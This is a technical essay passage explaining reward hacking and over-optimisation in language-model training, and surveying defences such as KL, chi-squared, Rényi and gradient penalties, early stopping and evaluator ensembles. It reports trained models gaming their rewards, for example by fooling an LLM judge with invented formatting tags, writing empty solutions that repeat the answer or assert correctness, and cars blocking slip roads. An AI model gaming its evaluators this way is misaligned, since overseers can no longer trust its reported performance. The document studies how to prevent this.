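A developer with some true scores can also skip the angle and look for the peak directly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this for best-of-*n* sampling, where stopping early means choosing a smaller *n*. Their method, HedgeTune, has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of answers and score each with both the proxy and the true reward.
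2. Replace each proxy score with its rank *u*, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
3. Use the fact that the best of *n* answers has rank *u* with density *nu*^(*n*−1) to calculate the expected true reward for any *n*.
4. Choose the *n* at which this expected reward stops rising.

Suppose the true reward of an answer with rank *u* is *u* − ½*u*²⁰. It rises with the proxy for most answers but falls among roughly the top 11%. The average of *u*^*k* over best-of-*n* answers is *n*/(*n* + *k*), so the expected true reward is

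*n*/(*n* + 1) − ½*n*/(*n* + 20)

The true score is 0.48 for a single answer, peaks at 0.75 for best-of-8, and drops to 0.57 for best-of-100. The developer needs true scores only once, to find the peak, and can then use best-of-8 on new questions of the same kind.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the curve can't turn more often than the true reward does as the proxy rank increases. One peak is guaranteed only if the true reward itself has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, which would make the search easy but is too strong. Suppose the good answers are those the proxy ranks in the top 10% but outside the top 0.1%, plus those in the top 0.001%. The best of 50 is then good 95% of the time, the best of 5,000 only 6% of the time, and the best of a million almost always, so the curve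 has both a peak and a trough.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that ranked 60,000 answers correctly except for the top 5%, which it put in the wrong order. They combined HedgeTune with a softer form of selection, which picks one of the *n* answers at random, favouring those with higher scores. From about *n* = 50, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer. They also found the peak for trained proxy reward models, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. When a proxy was consistently at odds with the gold reward, the best choice was to return a random answer.

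The gold model had scored every answer in that dataset, 12,600 for each question, so the experiment doesn't show how few true scores would be enough. The researchers suggest that a language model or a more expensive reward model could supply the scores in practice. HedgeTune would then find where that model's scores peak, but the model is itself a proxy and may share the errors of the first.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune and calibrate it on only 200 questions with known answers. In the simplest version, each possible answer gets the score

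α × ln(probability under the language model) + β × proxy reward

The 200 questions determine the weights α and β. The researchers tested this on multiple-choice science questions, using a model that was right 63.4% of the time on its own and a constructed proxy whose accuracy they could vary. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, a version equivalent to HedgeTune set β to zero and ignored it. When they allowed β to be negative, accuracy on the remaining 4,041 questions rose above what the model achieved alone, because a proxy that reliably favours wrong answers helps rule them out. Without true answers, a developer couldn't tell such a proxy from a good one.

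They also used 200 school mathematics problems to calibrate a weighted pool of four small language models, which chose among up to 200 answers to each new problem. With Qwen2-1.5B writing the answers, average accuracy rose from 44.1% to 66.0%. The best uncalibrated method reached 63.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on calibration. With the strongest of the four models writing the answers, calibration gave no advantage. Still, the results support the earlier point that a small set of true labels can be enough to choose one or a few numbers.

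### Do warning signs come before the fall?

If the proxy's own scores showed when to stop, there would be no need to measure true scores. Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the highest proxy scores could serve as such a sign, using 13 reward models and five kinds of task, including mathematics, science and programming. Each question had 32 answers whose correctness was known. The researchers used half of the data to choose a cap on *n* for cases that looked risky, and the other half to check whether the cap helped.

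Each sign was scored by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen case where the cap helped as riskier than one where it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The spread of the proxy scores gave 0.355, with a margin of error that included 0.5, so the proxy's scores alone were useless as a warning. Two simple checks against true labels worked well. Comparing the correctness of the four highest-scored answers with the average for all answers gave 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy gave 0.972.

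Capping the number of answers helped in only 9 of 130 tests, eight of them on programming tasks, so for most of these reward models accuracy did not fall with up to 32 answers. Where the top-scored answers were worse than average, the cap raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at *n* = 2 answers and had fallen 5.9 points by *n* = 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points, so the right cap was a single answer, which means no selection.

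Even true labels can't reveal problems with answers that the sample doesn't contain. Suppose a reward model works well except on the top 0.01% of its scores, where every answer is bad. The highest-scoring of 32 answers comes from that region 0.3% of the time, which no ordinary test would detect. The highest-scoring of 10,000 comes from it 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample can rule out a later fall, and they advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested. Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* formula did extrapolate correctly, so real curves can be smooth, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

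In reinforcement learning, the policy can also start to produce answers that were absent from any earlier check. More capable agents often exploit flaws in a reward that weaker agents don't. Past some threshold of capability, an agent's behaviour can change in kind, and its true reward then drops sharply. A two-state example from Karwowski and colleagues suggests how this can happen. A slightly larger angle between the proxy and the true reward makes training end at a different corner of the polytope, with a completely different policy. A developer who checks the true reward only occasionally may see steady improvement at one check and a much worse policy at the next, but frequent checks would catch the drop sooner.

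## Does penalising distance from the starting model solve the problem?

Developers who lack the true scores needed to choose a stopping point often try to keep the policy close to the starting model by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence between the two. This reduces the net reward for favouring answers that the starting model rarely gives, which are the ones the reward model is most likely to misjudge. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is good or bad, and a large enough error in the reward can outweigh it.

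### What the penalised policy looks like

With a penalty of strength β, training aims to maximise

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The best policy has a simple form. Raising π(*y*), the probability of answer *y*, by a tiny amount changes the objective at a rate of *r*(*y*) − β[ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1], where *r*(*y*) is the proxy reward. At the optimum this rate is the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would help. So ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) equals *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant, and

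π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier.) The optimum is the starting model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Suppose the starting model gives ordinary answers 90% of the time, good ones 9% and flawed ones 1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model gives them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × 1, 0.09 × 2.72 and 0.01 × 7.39. Dividing each by their sum gives the second row of the table:

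| Penalty strength β | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | −0.70 |

As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises and then falls, as it does over a long training run. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping.

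*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the proxy reward into a true part and a spurious part. The weight exp(*r*/β) is then a product of two factors, one for each part, with the same β in both. Strengthening the penalty means raising β, which reduces the influence of the true part along with that of the spurious part.

When the reward is simply pass or fail, the penalty does not change the share of wrong answers among those that pass. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers to a question are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the checking program, and the rest fail. One in five accepted answers is then wrong. All accepted answers get the same reward, so the optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the share stays at one in five for any β.

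Actual training departs from this optimum. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny network that learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 questions, their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer. When all 64 shared the same one, it was 16.0% on average, though single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With larger training steps, the shared wrong answer's share rose by 60 percentage points on average.

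The questions affect each other because they share the network's parameters. Training on a question where a wrong answer is accepted makes the network more likely to give that answer on every question, and training on one where it is rejected makes the network less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own parameters, the difference between shared and separate wrong answers disappeared.

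### Why staying close should help

People usually compare answers written by the starting model, so the reward model tends to be most accurate on answers of that kind. A limit on KL divergence restricts how often the policy can give any other kind. If the starting model gives some type of answer with probability *q* and the policy gives it with probability *p*, the KL divergence is at least

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

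If the starting model gives a type of answer once in a million times, a policy that gives it half the time must have a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats from the starting model. A policy within 1 nat can give it at most about 10% of the time.

The penalty controls how often the policy gives unfamiliar answers, but not how much the reward model can overrate them. If the reward model overrates them by at most 1 point, giving them 10% of the time adds at most 0.1 to the average reward. But if it overrates some of them by a million points, giving those 0.001% of the time adds 10.

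### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when such rare, enormous errors make the penalty fail. It treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−*ct*), and a light tail otherwise.

Their Theorem 1 shows that, for any distribution of rewards with a heavy upper tail, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small. The proof moves a small amount of probability onto rewards above a threshold *t*. If that probability is *c*/*t*, the average rises by at least about *c*, however high the threshold. With a heavy tail, the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

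For example, suppose a policy gives rewards above one million with probability 0.00001. The formula above gives the cost for two different tails:

| Chance of a reward above *t* in the starting model | Chance of a reward above one million | Rise in average reward | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*t*² (heavy) | 10⁻¹² | about 20 | 0.00015 nats |
| exp(−*t*) (light) | about 10^(−434,294) | about 10 | 10 nats |

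The rise is 20 in the first row because rewards above one million average two million with the heavy tail. Raising the threshold to one billion and cutting the probability to 0.00000001 leaves both rises unchanged. The distance from the starting model falls to 0.0000002 nats with the heavy tail but stays at 10 nats with the light tail.

Theorem 2 shows the converse for a quantity with a light tail: limiting the KL divergence also limits the quantity's average, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. So if true value has a light tail but the error has a heavy one, a policy that barely differs from the starting model can earn enormous proxy reward while its true value stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

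Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, so one can raise the probability of every text above the threshold by the same factor, then calculate the token probabilities that produce this distribution. The distance from the starting model is the same as before. None of the three theorems requires the error to be independent of the true value.

Theorem 4 assumes that error and true value are independent. If both also have light tails and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This is because the weight in the formula for the optimum, exp((*V* + *X*)/β) for true value *V* and error *X*, equals exp(*V*/β) × exp(*X*/β). Since *V* and *X* are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of *V*, so the policy gains as much true value as it would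 with a perfect reward model and the same β.

For instance, if true value *V* and error *X* are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, optimising the proxy with a penalty of β = 0.5 raises average true value by 1²/0.5 = 2 and average error by 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5. The proxy reward rises by 2.5, so 80% of the gain is real, as in the earlier essay example.

Heavy-tailed error can also cause trouble without a KL penalty. Theorems 5 and 6 replace the penalty with a simpler rule that picks at random among answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They also assume that error and true value are independent. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen answers approaches what it would be without selection, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error.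 If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also cover cases in between. Suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2. Choosing the top 20% by score gives an average quality of 0.81, and a stricter cutoff doesn't change that average. Their rule of thumb for power-law errors requires a correlation of 0.99995 between score and quality to safely choose the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-100 does.

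### Are real reward models like this?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 2. The scores were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

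Sampling seldom finds extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored as highly as possible. The best sequence scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable. A policy that used it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. That is very little reward for so much divergence, so the search gave no evidence of catastrophic Goodhart. But it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

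Theorem 4 implies that light-tailed errors can't explain over-optimisation if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect, as Gao and colleagues do, that the errors depend on the answers.

One of their examples shows how much this matters. True quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers without error if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the mediocre answers in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. But a score above 6 comes from a mediocre answer over a million times as often as from an excellent one, because errors never raise the scores of excellent answers. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the chosen answers returns to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an even worse case, in which the error's tail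 is heaviest for the worst answers and the average quality of the top scorers falls without limit.

A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed problem by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can distort the goal when large values are real, as they are for a program that trades shares. A cap also doesn't prevent errors that depend on quality, like those in the example with mediocre answers.

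### Reward models that pass their tests

Reward model errors can lead to a bad policy even without heavy tails. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently small average error guarantees a good policy. But they also prove that for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can stay within that error and still lead to a bad policy. They show that similar problems remain when training penalises distance from the starting model.

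Suppose the true rewards of the starting model's answers are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores every answer correctly except one in a million, which has a true reward of −2 but gets a score of 18. Its average error on the starting model's answers is 0.00002, and a test on 1,000 of them will miss the flaw 99.9% of the time.

Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the overrated answers. With β = 1 it gives them 97.5% of the time, and average true reward falls to −1.93. With β = 2 it gives them 0.7% of the time, and average true reward rises to 0.48. Halving a penalty that works well therefore makes it fail almost completely, and the test doesn't show which strength is safe. Comparing the trained policy's own answers would reveal the flaw, but that requires new human judgements.

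### Charging more for rare answers

KL divergence charges little for making a rare answer much more common, because it averages the *logarithm* of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ² = average over the new policy's behaviour of (new probability / old probability) − 1

An answer that becomes 1,000 times as probable counts as 6.9 in the average that gives KL divergence and as 999 in the average that gives χ². In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of one million, the KL divergence is 0.00015, but χ² is about 100. χ² remains about 100 if the threshold rises to one billion.

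Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a guarantee on this measure. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the starting policy. With gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, they prove that

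true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²) )

Suppose the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 4. If the correlation *r* is 0.8, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375. If *r* is only 0.5, the lower bound is −0.46, so the policy may have become worse. The formula is a reason to subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, with a larger multiple when the correlation is weaker.

The bound is positive only if the proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds √(1 − *r*²). If *r* is the cosine of an angle θ, this threshold is sin θ, as in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. Unlike their angle, *r* gives more weight to what the starting policy does often, so a developer can estimate *r* from ordinary outputs and a set of true scores.

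This estimate can still miss rare errors. In the example with the one-in-a-million answers, the exact correlation is about 0.9998. With the penalty set from that value, giving those answers with probability *p* raises the proxy reward by 18*p* but adds a penalty of 20*p*, so it lowers the penalised reward. But a developer who estimates *r* from 1,000 answers will almost certainly find a perfect correlation and set the penalty to zero. The guarantee also doesn't cover a policy that does something the starting policy never does, because χ² is then infinite.

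Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty so that it compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The usual KL penalty compares the actions the policies choose in the same situation, but in a task with many steps, slightly different actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two approaches are equivalent.

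They tested this in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast and everyone else waited. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better:

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
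|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty prevented reward hacking in all five settings, but its further gains varied widely. In glucose control, it closed 86% of the gap between the starting policy and one trained on the true reward, but in pandemic response it closed only 11%. For the chatbot, it did only slightly better than the KL penalty. These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

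### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train for the worst case. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. For a given policy, the worst possible true gain is

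*r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 4, the newer bound is 1.2 − 0.79 = 0.41, slightly better than Laidlaw and colleagues' 0.375. The two bounds become positive at exactly the same point, so the newer one doesn't certify any policy that the older one doesn't. But it measures the worst case more accurately, which can lead training to a different policy.

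In tests on the same five environments, the method had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and roughly similar true rewards. Both methods train a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the starting policy does. Part of the improvement came from training this network more thoroughly, which also made the older method more robust.

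The method still needs a value for *r*. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case result, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. They say there is no principled way to choose it yet. Using the worst-case result is better than choosing *r* with the true reward, but a guarantee that assumes *r* = 0.9 fails if the actual correlation is 0.5.

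They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This rules out many implausible worst cases, and the resulting weights show which features a policy is most likely to exploit. But this version's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature that the training had left out. Proxies often omit features, so the extra assumption is risky.

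### Penalties for heavy tails

Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL divergence as the order-1 case. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), which is 4.6 nats in the heavy-tailed example. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the rise in proxy reward for many heavy-tailed reward distributions, such as those with tails like exp(−√*t*). The proof doesn't cover power-law tails like 1/*t*².

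To test this, they made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to a power of up to 10 while keeping their signs. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but a power of 8 turns a score of 2 into 256. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off.

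The same contrast appeared when a policy attacked a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens. The theorem, however, limits only how far the *proxy* reward can rise. This limit removes the incentive to seek out a few very large errors but doesn't guarantee that the remaining gain is true reward. For example, a grader with a moderate preference for long essays has no heavy tail of errors to control, yet it can still reward length over quality.

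### Steering towards smooth rewards

The penalties so far treat distance from the starting model as a sign of risk, but a policy must move away from that model to improve. For this reason, some developers have dropped the KL penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) let the policy move freely but steer it away from sharp peaks in the reward.

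The argument assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, so that two answers with nearly the same meaning deserve nearly the same score. If the reward model gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy at a sharp peak, where small changes to its parameters cause a large drop in reward, produces many such pairs, while a policy on a broad, flat maximum produces few.

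The training objective therefore subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient. To calculate this penalty's effect on the update, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one experiment this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

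The table compares this with a KL penalty, using models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. For instruction following, it gives the percentage of answers that a GPT-4.1 model preferred to reference answers, and for school mathematics, the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
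| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, language model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, language model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics, fixed rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

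The largest differences are in the rows where a language model judged the answers. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. When fixed rules scored the answers, which are harder to fool, the smaller model did worse with the KL penalty than without it.

A related experiment suggests that the result depends on the path training takes as well as the optimum it aims for. Developers sometimes train in stages, resetting the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy at the start of each one. At the theoretical optimum, each stage multiplies probabilities by another exp(*r*/β), so five stages give the same result as one stage with a penalty of β/5. Yet on a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no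 single weaker penalty matched this. Within each stage, the length of the gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error all fell together once the reward had stabilised.

The smoothness assumption can also make the method fail. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, and could then cause reward hacking, though they didn't see this in their experiments. It could plausibly happen with the essay grader that favours length. If the grader's bonus stopped growing at 2,000 words, all longer essays would get the same undeserved bonus, making the reward flat but wrong. The smoothness argument is also weaker in mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong.

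### Penalising only suspicious images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, train image generators with a KL penalty on only the images that the proxy seems to overrate, roughly 10% of each batch, because an image whose reward is accurate needs no penalty.

GARDO looks for images that the proxy may be overrating by comparing the proxy with two other reward models. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy, then subtracts the image's average share on the other two models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but an average of 30% on the others gets a suspicion score of 0.65. GARDO also resets the reference model from time to time and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

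One proxy in the experiments measured whether a program could read the text in an image, and another whether the image contained the right objects in the right arrangement. The table also gives scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training:

| Method | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
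| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The model trained with GARDO learned the tasks about as well as one trained with no penalty and avoided most of the damage to image quality. On the object task, though, its HPSv3 score ended below the starting model's, whereas training with an ordinary penalty on every image raised the score. The selective penalty and the resets account for only part of the benefit, because quality was noticeably lower without the credit for diversity.

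Some of the paper's other evidence is less independent than it looks, because its unseen measures of quality include the two auxiliary reward models that GARDO uses to decide which images to penalise. The method depends on these models not sharing the proxy's flaw. If the proxy and both auxiliary models overrate images with garish colours, their rankings will agree and the policy can produce such images without any penalty.

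## What helps when the proxy itself is wrong?

Correcting a systematic error in a proxy requires information about the true goal that the proxy lacks. Worst-group training uses labels that identify the neglected groups, and retraining a reward model in rounds uses new human comparisons. Other remedies add evaluators, true answers, expert labels or more detailed marking criteria. These help only if they don't share the proxy's errors and they cover the outputs where the proxy is wrong.

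### A model that marks its own answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model using only its own judgement of its answers. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each training step had three parts:

1. The model wrote six solutions to each problem.
2. The same model then read the problem and each solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".
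3. The training program made solutions with above-average rewards more probable.

The model began with about 30% of its answers correct and passed 90% after a short run. It improved almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, probably because checking a solution is easier than finding one.

Rentschler and Roberts then trained it for much longer. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed as the model learned to write text that made its own "Yes" more probable. The solutions became formulaic and had little to do with the problems. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

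Stopping early based on true accuracy avoids this collapse and loses little here, because accuracy had already levelled off. But it doesn't correct the evaluator, which would still approve the same empty solutions in another run.

### Why averaging evaluators isn't enough

Rentschler and Roberts next used four evaluators: the model itself and fixed versions of three models from other developers. The reward, the average of their four log-probabilities, rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because most of the evaluators gave high scores to the same empty patterns.

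Averaging removes only the errors that evaluators make independently. Suppose each evaluator's error is the sum of a shared part with variance *C* and an independent part with variance *E*. The average of *K* evaluators then has an error variance of

*C* + *E*/*K*

If the error that evaluators share and the error independent to each one both have a standard deviation of 5 points, a single evaluator's total error has a standard deviation of 7.1. Averaging four evaluators reduces this to 5.6, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 5.0.

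Averaging can also change which flaw training exploits. Suppose one trick adds 12 points to the first evaluator's score and nothing to the other three, while another adds 5 points to all four. Training against the first evaluator alone favours the first trick. But that trick raises the average by only 3 points, while the second raises it by 5, so training against the average favours the trick that works on all four evaluators.

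In 2023, Coste and colleagues concluded in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that using several reward models together reduces the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year, in *Helping or Herding?*, that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. According to Wang and colleagues, evaluators and policies that adapt to each other during training often end up with the same blind spots. But a fixed evaluator is vulnerable too. When Rentschler and Roberts used a single fixed model from another developer as the evaluator, accuracy peaked and then declined with two of the models they tried.

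### Discounting rewards when evaluators disagree

Disagreement between evaluators can serve as a warning that a reward is unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives each action the score

estimated value / (1 + λ(½*m* + ½*h*))

where *m* is the standard deviation among several value estimates that the agent has learned, *h* is the standard deviation among human ratings, and λ sets the strength of the discount. With λ = 2, an action with an estimated value of 8 and *m* = *h* = 1 scores 8/3, or 2.7. An action with a value of 5 and *m* = *h* = 0.1 scores 5/1.2, or 4.2, so the agent prefers it.

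Singha tested this in a small grid world where some squares are traps, which give the agent a reward but count against the true goal. In a 10 × 10 grid, the discount reduced visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard agent. In a 6 × 6 grid, the agent's average true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard agent. However, reaching the goal adds 10 points, each step subtracts 0.1 and an episode lasts at most 40 steps, so an agent that avoided the traps but never reached the goal would also score −4.0.

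The method assumes that evaluators disagree more where the reward is more wrong. Singha made this true in the experiment by simulating three human raters and making one much less consistent at the traps than elsewhere. If the raters had all overrated the traps by the same amount, *h* would have been zero there. Training also takes two to three times as much compute because the method learns several value estimates, and the paper doesn't test it on language models.

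### A few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts had much more success when they gave the evaluator the correct answers to some of the problems. They added these answers to the prompt that asked whether a solution was right. Accuracy stayed stable throughout a long run when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it had answers to only 1%.

They suggest that the true answers give the evaluator a fixed reference for judging correctness. Only the evaluator's prompt includes the true answer, so the model can't write honest solutions for the checked problems and empty ones for the rest.

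Using the logarithm of the evaluator's "Yes" probability as the reward may also help. Suppose a correct solution gets a "Yes" probability of 95%, and an empty but confident one gets 99%. Writing empty solutions to every problem then raises the reward by ln 0.99 − ln 0.95, or 0.04. But if the evaluator has the true answer on 1% of problems and gives empty solutions to those a "Yes" probability of only 0.1%, the reward on them falls by 6.9. Averaged over all problems, that is a loss of 0.07, which is larger than the gain. If the reward were the probability itself, writing empty solutions would gain 0.04 and lose only 0.01, so it would still raise the average reward.

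A reward based on true answers can still be flawed, because a correct answer is only a proxy for sound reasoning. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the problem during training, then replaced it with a random one in the test. Models trained on correctness learned to justify whatever answer they were given, whether the reward came from the true answers or from the evaluator. The researchers then trained a model by asking the evaluator instead whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one. This model ignored the false answers and solved over 80% of the test problems. The new question described the goal better and required no extra labels.

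### Flaws that ordinary samples miss

On GSM8K, the empty solutions eventually appeared on so many problems that checking 1% of the problems was enough. A flaw that affects only rare outputs is harder to find. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a model almost always gives good outputs, and a judge (a language model that scores outputs) overrates the few bad ones.

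Suppose 0.1% of outputs are bad. Good outputs have a true score of 0 and bad ones −1. The judge scores good outputs correctly but gives bad ones +1. It is off by 2 points on one output in a thousand, so its mean squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, which looks excellent.

Now suppose training reweights each output by exp(*p* × score), where *p* is the optimisation pressure. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with *p* equal to 1/β. At *p* = 10, the weight of the bad outputs is 0.001 × exp(10) = 22.0 and that of the good ones is 0.999, so about 96% of the new model's outputs are bad. Less pressure does much less damage:

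| Optimisation pressure *p* | Share of bad outputs |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

Experts who label the original model's outputs will probably miss a flaw this rare, since they would need to label about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. But if the company first trains a copy of the model against the flawed judge, nearly all of the copy's outputs will show the flaw.

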